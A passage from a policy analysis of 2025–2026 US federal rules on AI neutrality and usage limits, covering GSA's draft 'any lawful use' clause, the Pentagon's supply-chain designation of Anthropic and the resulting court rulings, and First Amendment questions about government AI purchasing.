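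In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth demanded both ideological neutrality and freedom from developers' usage limits. GSA did the same for civilian buyers on March 6, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In both documents, officials treated usage limits and political slant as the same fault, because they saw each as a company putting its own values into a government tool.

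There is some logic to that. A developer that bans a use because its staff dislike the government's policy is making a political choice, much like one that trains a model to criticize the policy. But a developer can also ban a use because its model does the job badly, which is not a political reason. To remove only the ideological limits, a government would have to ask about the reason for each one, whereas "any lawful use" terms remove them all regardless of the reason.

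### GSA's March draft

The first draft of GSA's clause gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company behind the model. The clause took precedence over any conflicting company policy or commercial agreement.

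This would have made one of the requirements in Vought's memo rather pointless, because an agency would have collected the developer's acceptable use policy and then signed a contract overriding any part of it that restricted a lawful government purpose.

GSA added that contractors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights to comply with the rule on refusals. The law firm Baker Botts concluded that the rule was aimed at operational safeguards, meaning system prompts, filters and restrictions on use.

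Suppose a scientist at a health agency asks a chatbot how a strain of bird flu might adapt to people, and the chatbot refuses. If a filter caused the refusal, the contractor would have had to switch it off for that request. If the usage policy prohibited such research, the contract would have overridden the policy. If the developer had trained the model to refuse, the contractor would not have had to retrain it, so the scientist would still have had no answer and the agency would probably have looked for a different model.

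The draft would therefore have removed the safeguards that are easiest to adjust and left the hardest. A developer can relax a filter for a verified government laboratory and keep it for everyone else, whereas training affects every user of that version of the model. A developer that expected to lose its filters would have had a reason to put more restrictions into training, where the scientist could not change them.

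GSA did not define "discretionary". A filter that a law requires is presumably not discretionary, but developers adopt most safety measures voluntarily. The license also covered only lawful purposes, but a filter can't detect a user's purpose. It would receive the same question about bird flu from the scientist as from someone who had stolen her password.

Baker Botts also saw a conflict with the neutrality terms in the same clause. The firm argued that developers often make a model refuse in areas where it can't answer reliably, so removing those refusals could break the duty to be truthful. This is a real problem, but developers can avoid it because the truth-seeking principle lets a model answer and say that it is unsure. The firm overstated the clause's effect when it wrote that the clause "prohibits vendors from maintaining safety restrictions", since refusals produced by training could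 stay.

The draft was also more negotiable than people debating it suggested. Its last paragraph let an agency and a vendor revise parts of the clause for an individual order, including the license and the rule on refusals but not the neutrality principles. A developer could therefore have kept its ban on surveillance if the agency placing the order agreed. Getting onto the contract would have been harder. Baker Botts described the terms as take-it-or-leave-it for companies on GSA's main Schedule program, who would have had 60 days to accept them or lose access.

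GSA dropped both terms from its June draft, most likely because the companies objected. Baker Botts had pointed out that overriding commercial terms reversed a decade of GSA's efforts to accommodate them. GSA tightened the neutrality duty in the same draft, so it evidently thought a developer could supply a neutral model and still keep its limits on use.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

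When the department demanded "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to give up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits:

- **Surveillance:** he argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance of Americans possible, which existing law "was not written to address". Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.
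- **Autonomous weapons:** he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and in January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments.

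The department's most practical complaint was that it would have to call Anthropic in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had said this at a meeting on December 4. An officer who had to call a supplier during an attack would have good reason to object. But the proposal concerned exceptions to two limits, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in military decisions.

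### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It was strange to threaten both, because the designation implies that Claude endangers national security, while compelling Anthropic to supply it implies that Claude is essential.

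Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out.

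A little over an hour later, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also banned anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

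Trump accused Anthropic of wanting the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Neither man complained about any of Claude's answers. The title of Trump's 2025 order used "woke" to describe AI that distorts facts for the sake of diversity, but by February 2026 he was also using the word for Anthropic's refusal to sell its product for two purposes.

Agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi and said it stood with the president "in rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". The Treasury, the State Department and others also ended or blocked their use of Claude.

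On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He described Claude as a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which was the closest the department came to complaining about neutrality. He also cited contract terms that went beyond the law, Anthropic's supposed demand for an approval role, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

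### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation was made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law, and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. A federal court in San Francisco took the challenge to the first designation, along with the challenge to Trump's order to civilian agencies. The challenge to the second went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

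| Date (2026) | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the § 3252 designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the § 4713 designation |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the § 4713 designation, 2–1 |

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused § 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system, and it does not allow the secretary to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

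Lin relied heavily on technical facts. After delivering a model to the military, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. It can only offer a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim and wrote only about the risk of tampered updates. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

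Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to end its contracts with the company and choose another vendor. But her judgment vacated the designation altogether, as the lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) note. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit's April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic, whereas Lin traced it to the company's speech. In explaining why they didn't intervene, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as quoted by MeriTalk, against judges managing how the military gets vital AI during a war.

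Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that Hegseth had to try less intrusive measures first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer said that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it.

Two of the three judges upheld the designation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found sufficient grounds for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority left it to the secretary to balance the risks of a new technology.

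On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words suggest the law was designed for other threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

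The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. Lin's ruling blocks the ban on civilian use, while the D.C. Circuit's leaves the military free to exclude Claude and to keep contractors from using it on defense work. The department was not waiting for the judges before moving off Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the migration was already well advanced.

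Lin's account of the evidence is more convincing than the D.C. Circuit's on whether Anthropic posed a special danger. Other developers could also tamper with an update, and the government kept working with Anthropic after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The D.C. Circuit's point about the limits of judges' expertise in wartime is stronger, but it supports letting the military change suppliers, which Lin also allowed.

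Neither case tests the neutrality requirement, because Hegseth based both designations on supply-chain laws. Other developers may still draw a lesson about neutrality from them. If a company publicly disagrees with the department over a contract term, officials may call the disagreement ideological and try to exclude the company from far more than that contract.

### What the other companies agreed to

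At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of which limits survived. Under Hegseth's strategy, the department presumably sought "any lawful use" language from all eight companies. A company can accept that language and still restrict its model by keeping trained refusals, running its own filters, or getting the government to write existing legal limits into the contract. Writing those limits into the contract changes little while the law stays the same, but it could matter if the government later loosened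 the law and the contract kept the old wording.

OpenAI's agreement includes "any lawful use" terms, and the company had reportedly also agreed with the department on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that the news site The Information published in March, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his opinion is not strong evidence. The two companies' approaches have different weaknesses. Technical safeguards can stop a prohibited request without relying on the customer's honesty, but they can also block legitimate work by mistake. Anthropic's contractual limits couldn't block any request, legitimate or prohibited, so they relied on the customer to comply.

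A group of OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with Hegseth and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Former military service secretaries and retired senior officers did the same.

### Who should decide which uses are acceptable?

Supporters of "any lawful use" terms argue that the government is more accountable than developers, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument doesn't depend on agreeing with Trump, because if developers could set limits on any lawful use, another company might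 refuse to support aid to Ukraine or the enforcement of civil rights law.

A single standard, the law, is also easier to teach and enforce than a separate list of banned uses from each developer. The military uses many models, often several inside one product, so with separate lists, officers would have to know which model they were using and what its contract allowed.

However, "veto" is a misleading word for what Anthropic had. The company could not see how the military used Claude or stop a use it disliked. Its options were to complain, sue for breach of contract or decline to renew. Both limits had been in its policy throughout the two years in which the department used Claude, granted the company a clearance and praised the product, so Anthropic did not wait until Claude was part of military systems to announce them. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another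 supplier.

The case for developers' limits is that "lawful" can be a low standard for a new technology. Suppose an agency lawfully buys phone location records for a million Americans. Its analysts could once have examined only a few thousand of them. A model could match every record with public posts and court files and write a profile of each person in days. Each step might be legal because legislators never imagined that anyone could do them all at that scale. Some of the most important rules on autonomous weapons are in the department's own directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

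A developer may also know things about its model that the buyer doesn't. Anthropic has seen Claude fail in training and in millions of ordinary uses, and some of those failures might never appear in the military's tests. But the military knows its own weapons, targets and procedures far better than Anthropic does, and it evaluates each model before approving it. Neither side knows enough to judge alone whether a model is reliable enough for a particular weapon.

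The two limits deserve different answers because reliability in weapons is mostly a question of fact, while surveillance is mostly a question of values. The developer and the department could agree on reliability tests, share the results and remove the weapons limit if the model passed. Until then, a developer is right to warn that its product isn't ready. Better tests won't settle how much the government should know about its citizens, and a contract with one company is a poor substitute for a law, because Anthropic's limit wouldn't protect anyone from an agency that switched to a competitor.

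Until Congress acts, a developer can decline to sell its product for a use it finds wrong, and the government can buy from someone else. Vought's memo supports that arrangement better than "any lawful use" terms do, because an agency that has read the acceptable use policy knows the developer's limits before it signs a contract.

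## Does the policy keep politics out of government AI or bring it in?

Trump's order singles out one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but most of the contract language that agencies have since written applies to any political slant. No agency is known to have punished a vendor under that language, and no developer appears to have attributed a model change to it. The administration has let politics into its AI purchases in other ways. Most visibly, it cut off Anthropic as a "woke" company after making Grok available to every agency.

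### The supporters' case

Supporters argue that the government shouldn't spend taxpayers' money on tools that give slanted answers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet released with the order, promises "reliable, objective information for Americans". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told reporters the same day that models would have to meet "a standard of truthfulness", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

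The argument is strongest for chatbots that serve the public. Taxpayers on either side of the abortion debate shouldn't have to pay for a benefits chatbot that argues for the other side. Many people already expect this restraint from civil servants. A clerk at a benefits office can explain who qualifies for food stamps without giving her opinion of the program.

In *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) defends a modest version of this idea. He thinks "strong" neutrality, in which a model has no built-in values, is a fantasy. But he considers it legitimate for a government to want "weak" neutrality, in which a model doesn't volunteer firm positions on contested political questions without making clear that it is doing so. Most of the order's requirements fit this weaker standard.

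Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist whom Sacks asked to help define "woke AI", argues differently in City Journal that every developer has to choose some values for its model, so a customer may reasonably care which ones. His example is Anthropic's constitution, the document of principles that the company uses in training, which he says includes ideas from critical race theory. He also says that many people consider Anthropic's AI the most left-wing. He offers no measurement of this, and Americans in Polarization Research Lab's study rated OpenAI's models the most slanted.

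Rufo's argument is also hard to reconcile with the word "neutrality". If every choice of values is ideological, the government's is too. He praises the order for supporting models "aligned with America's national interests", a political goal that isn't part of either principle.

Some support for the policy comes from older grievances against technology companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) that he helped draft the AI Action Plan and the executive orders that Trump signed with it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said skeptical conservatives think that the companies now building AI also built YouTube, which "we thought" censored conservatives, and that Gemini might do the same. Ball was explaining their distrust more than defending the order,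 and he worried that the distrust could become "a pretty unhealthy impulse". He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Supporters also say that disclosure is a mild remedy. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, disliked the order's style but found its text "pretty reasonable", as Oremus (2025) reports in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*. Arnold thought the policy would turn out fine if officials focused on disclosures, but that it would go badly if they applied ideological pressure.

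Not all agencies have kept the remedy mild. Under the Energy Department's clause, disclosing a slant wouldn't excuse it. Rozenshtein also hoped the order would encourage Google and OpenAI to publish their system prompts, as Anthropic and xAI do. Vought's memo does little to encourage that, because the public may never see the documents that agencies collect.

### One named ideology

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told Oremus that the order is not neutral, because it rules out some left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones. He is right about the order's text. In it, Trump lists five concepts he objects to, from critical race theory to systemic racism, and gives three examples of models that went too far in a progressive direction. He gives no example of a conservative error, although Grok had praised Hitler two weeks earlier. Sacks told reporters that "really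 DEI is the main one".

The White House fact sheet also presents the order as part of a wider campaign, listing it alongside orders that removed DEI programs from the Federal Aviation Administration, the Foreign Service, the military and federal contracting. A reader would reasonably conclude from that list that the government was taking a political side.

The criticism applies less strongly to the contract terms. Rozenshtein notes that Trump put nearly all the inflammatory language in the order's opening section and mentioned DEI only once after it. Vought's version of the principles names no ideology, and the Energy Department's clause forbids favoring any. A vendor whose model promoted conservative positions by default would breach that clause as clearly as one whose model promoted progressive positions.

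An official who wants to find left-wing bias can still use the opening section as a guide. Jain suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke". Suppose a patient asks a federal health agency's chatbot what treatments exist for gender dysphoria, and it describes them, along with the disputes over the evidence for treating minors. That answer satisfies the truth-seeking principle, and the patient asked for the information. But Trump's order defines DEI to include the incorporation of concepts like "transgenderism", so an official could cite the order when objecting to the answer.

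The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a policy and research institute, fears that models will leave out systemic racism and racial disparities unless users specifically ask about them. The order doesn't require such omissions. If an analyst asks why one county has more deaths in childbirth than another and researchers have linked the gap to race, the truth-seeking principle favors including the research. The concern is more plausible as a prediction about cautious companies, which may find it safer to leave the subject out.

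Critics also point to uneven treatment of the companies. In letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, Democratic senator Ed Markey accused Republicans of ignoring conservative bias in AI (Senator Markey's office, 2025). His main example was a Grok post that included the words "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, because the chatbot may be repeating what people have written about it.

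The reaction to Grok's antisemitic posts is better evidence. Few right-wing commentators responded to them, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), though conservative activists had seized on Gemini's pictures. The administration's response was similar, since GSA offered Grok across the government that September.

### Effects on the public's models

The order leaves the private market alone, but at the signing event Trump urged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". Rufo likewise wrote that AI companies are "free to select any operating ideology" and that federal contracting will "profoundly influence" the future of AI.

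Supporters and critics therefore largely agree that the policy could also change the AI products the public uses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that features companies add to win government contracts "often roll down to the user". Rufo welcomes this effect.

The size of the effect depends on how important the government is to developers as a customer. Rufo argues that the federal government is often big technology firms' largest customer. But xAI charged agencies only 42 cents each for Grok, and the Defense Department's 2025 agreements with four developers were worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with the cost of building frontier AI. The R Street Institute's *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* says the order is unlikely to change the market's direction.

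However, a developer may want more than contracts from an administration, such as permits for data centers, licenses to export chips or a friendly hearing on new legislation. It might therefore change its public model to please officials even if the contract is worth very little.

Developers can avoid changing their public models by making a separate version for the government. Venkatasubramanian, a former science official in the Biden White House, warned in Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) that the order could create "different classes of models" that give different answers. Separate versions would protect the public from the spillover that EFF fears, but federal employees and the public could get different accounts of the same issue. Anthropic already had a separate version for national security customers, so this is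 practical for at least some purchases.

EFF also predicted that developers would have to undo their work against racial and gender bias, making models less accurate. The Energy Department's clause instead requires contractors to test for demographic bias. EFF overstated the order's demands when it wrote that companies must "prove" their models are free of ideological bias, because the order lets vendors meet much of the neutrality principle through disclosure.

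The administration has also applied the argument outside purchasing. The White House's *Eliminating Discriminatory and Woke State AI Laws* (2025), a draft of a second executive order, cites the 2025 order to argue against state regulation. Limiting state laws would free private developers from rules, whereas critics had predicted federal control of chatbots. R Street's analysts had called such state laws the more serious "woke AI" problem, since they bind private companies whether or not they sell to the government. But some of those laws aim to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and people outside government would lose that protection.

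### What the First Amendment allows

EFF agrees with the policy's supporters that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views. The constitutional dispute is about whether the government can also use contracts to control what companies say elsewhere. Four Supreme Court rulings define most of the boundary between the two.

| Ruling | What the government did | Outcome | Equivalent for AI |
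|---|---|---|---|
| *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) | Barred abortion counseling in a family planning program it paid for | Allowed | An agency rejects a chatbot that gives slanted answers |
| *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) | Allegedly ended a trash hauler's contract because he had criticized officials | Contractors have protection against retaliation | An agency drops a vendor because its chief executive criticized Trump |
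| *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) | Required groups fighting HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution | Unconstitutional | An agency requires a vendor to renounce DEI as a company |
| *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) | Allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with a gun-rights group | The group could sue | An official threatens a developer with an investigation unless its public chatbot changes |

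Rozenshtein thinks the order is probably constitutional under *Rust*. He argues that the two principles work like product specifications because they apply only to the models the government buys. A vendor can sell a neutral chatbot to the Interior Department and a partisan one to everybody else.

He thinks the best counterargument is that developers can't realistically keep the two apart. If a developer trains one model for all its customers, it has to change everyone's model to satisfy the government. The contract would then control speech outside it, which *Alliance for Open Society* forbids. The developer could argue that the model's answers are its own speech, or that the public has a right to receive them without government interference.

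Rozenshtein gives two reasons why this argument is weak against the order. First, Trump banned only judgments that developers "intentionally" encode. Developers add these judgments mostly in later training, and they can train different versions of one base model for different customers. Second, vendors can comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing documents, without changing the model.

Both reasons are less convincing for the Energy Department's clause, because its general ban on favoring a viewpoint applies whatever the developer intended or disclosed. The department issued the clause nine months after he wrote. A developer would have a better case against it than against the order, but would still have to show that it couldn't reasonably supply a separate version for Energy's staff, such as one with an added system prompt.

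The government has less freedom when it pays other people to express their own opinions. FIRE, a free-speech group, cites a case in which the University of Virginia violated the First Amendment by denying funds to a student magazine because of its religious viewpoint. The fund existed to help students express their own messages, not the university's. An agency that buys a chatbot for its own website is in a different position, but if the government attached the neutrality principles to research grants for universities building their own models, the universities could make a stronger objection.

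Under *Umbehr*, an agency's motive for ending a contract matters. Suppose an agency ends a chatbot contract and says the model failed a bias test. If emails show that officials ordered the test the day after the developer's chief executive criticized the president on television, the developer could claim retaliation. The agency could still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway. A vague neutrality standard makes this easier to show, because almost any model will fail some bias test.

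The trash hauler in that case already had a contract, and the Court declined to decide whether the same protection covers companies bidding for their first one. A new developer that lost a competition because officials disliked its politics would therefore have a less certain claim than an established supplier.

*Vullo* applies to pressure outside the contract. Officials may try to persuade companies, so Trump's appeal to reject Marxism was probably lawful. But an official who threatened a developer with a regulatory investigation unless it made its public chatbot kinder to the president would probably be coercing it. The developer could sue whether or not it had a government contract.

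Markey called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged the companies to fight it. His view is hard to reconcile with *Rust*, at least while agencies apply the principles only to what they buy. CDT took a more defensible position. It called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could turn into a weapon, but Jain told Oremus that the risk of a First Amendment challenge depended on how officials applied the order. R Street's analysts also thought the order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment, although they called it a potentially "dangerous precedent".

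No lawsuit against the order itself appears to have attracted public attention, though one may exist. Developers have had little reason to sue, since they can comply largely with documents they already publish and a lawsuit could antagonize a customer. Anthropic's lawsuits did not challenge the order, although the retaliation that the trial judge in San Francisco found is the kind of conduct that *Umbehr* forbids.

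People who think a federal chatbot is biased can't use the order to sue, because Trump states in the Federal Register text that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. Public Citizen could ask Vought to bar Grok under the two principles, but not sue to enforce them.

### The enforcement record

No agency is publicly known to have refused an offer, demanded a correction or ended a contract because a model violated the neutrality requirement. Agencies also don't appear to have published users' reports of biased answers. They don't have to publish any of this, so such cases may have occurred without becoming public.

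The terms are also very new. Vought's memo is less than a year old, and only in October did GSA's clause become mandatory and the Defense Department send out its templates. In most cases, an agency would have had only a few months to buy a chatbot, receive a complaint, notify the vendor and wait for a correction. Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will in October that "we'll just have to see what this looks like in practice".

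The lack of public reports is better evidence against open political attacks than against quiet pressure. If an agency had expelled a major developer for failing a neutrality test, the company or a competitor would probably have said so publicly, as happened with Anthropic's dispute over usage limits. But nobody would hear about a reseller that deleted a sentence from its system prompt after a contracting officer called.

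Anthropic's history gives some support to each side. Rufo named its models as a leading example of left-wing bias in July 2025, yet federal agencies kept using Claude for seven more months. If the administration had wanted to use the order to remove progressive models, Claude would have been the obvious target. When Trump turned against the company, he called it "woke", but the government relied on supply-chain laws. In a letter released that day (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Markey and Senator Chris Van Hollen described threats over Anthropic's limits on military use, not over any neutrality term.

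Critics who feared a political campaign against a disfavored company were therefore partly right, though the government used other means. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favors light regulation, said in June that the administration's AI priorities seemed to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he also worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". Trump later said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports.

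### Whether developers changed their models

When Trump signed the order, OpenAI said it already complied, but most other companies avoided the subject. According to The Star, Microsoft declined to comment, and Google, Meta and Anthropic didn't immediately respond. xAI called Trump's AI announcements a "positive step" but didn't answer a question about how the order would affect Grok.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias that autumn. The timing suggests that the order may have encouraged them, because a vendor could give such results to a federal buyer. But the companies also had commercial reasons to publish, since many customers dislike a chatbot that preaches. Publishing a test also doesn't show that a company changed its model.

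The best available evidence from a year later suggests that the order had not removed the political lean that bothered its supporters. According to 商傳媒, a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right-leaning side.

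These figures look very different from the scores above 90% that Anthropic has reported for Claude's even-handedness, but the two tests may measure different things. A model could help both sides equally well with their own arguments, as Anthropic's test requires, and still lean left when a user asks a general question about the same issue.

The Post's results are hard to reconcile with Rufo's claim, made in the week of the signing, that Trump had already turned AI away from "woke". They also count against the prediction that companies would quickly give the public more conservative models to please Trump. But the order may still have had an effect. Without the same test on models from before July 2025, we can't tell whether the lean had shrunk, and a developer might have adjusted only the version it sells to agencies.

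Self-censorship on particular subjects would be harder to detect. A developer might decide not to build a tool for studying racial gaps in health care, or might leave systemic racism out of a list of possible causes. Neither decision would necessarily change a model's average score on a political test, and the developer would have no reason to announce either.

### The same terms under another president

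Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told the Associated Press that ideological neutrality in AI is "really just unworkable". He was one of several people on the right and in free-speech groups who objected to letting the government define neutrality, whether or not Trump's definition is a good one. Greg Lukianoff, FIRE's president, told R Street that things "always get hairy" when officials decide what such principles mean in practice.

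A political condition on federal money can change when a new administration takes office, as the rule that the Supreme Court upheld in *Rust* did. Ronald Reagan's administration limited abortion counseling at federally funded clinics, and Bill Clinton suspended the limits in 1993. Donald Trump's first administration brought back a similar rule in 2019, and Joe Biden's removed it two years later.

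A later president could do the same with AI by replacing "DEI" in the order with another example of a dogma, such as climate denial or white nationalism. Many agencies wouldn't need new contract language. Under the Energy Department's ban on favoring a viewpoint, an official in a Democratic administration could object to a chatbot that gives more space to arguments against affirmative action than to arguments for it. GSA's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" would also let a new administration write its own test questions.

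Public Citizen's letters about Grok show how such a case might look. They relied on Trump's two principles, so a president who disliked Elon Musk could accept the group's argument without changing the order. xAI would then face the vague standard that its competitors face now, and *Rust* would protect the new president's choice of product as much as it protects Trump's.

Some of the current rules may not last through Trump's term. Vought's memo will expire more than a year before the term ends unless the budget office renews it, and a new GSA administrator could withdraw the agency's clause more easily than a formal rule.

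Vendors could remain liable for what they write today even if a new president revokes the order. The government generally has six years to sue under the False Claims Act, and sometimes up to ten. A company that knowingly exaggerated its model's neutrality to win a contract in 2026 could have to defend that statement to a Justice Department under an administration with very different politics.
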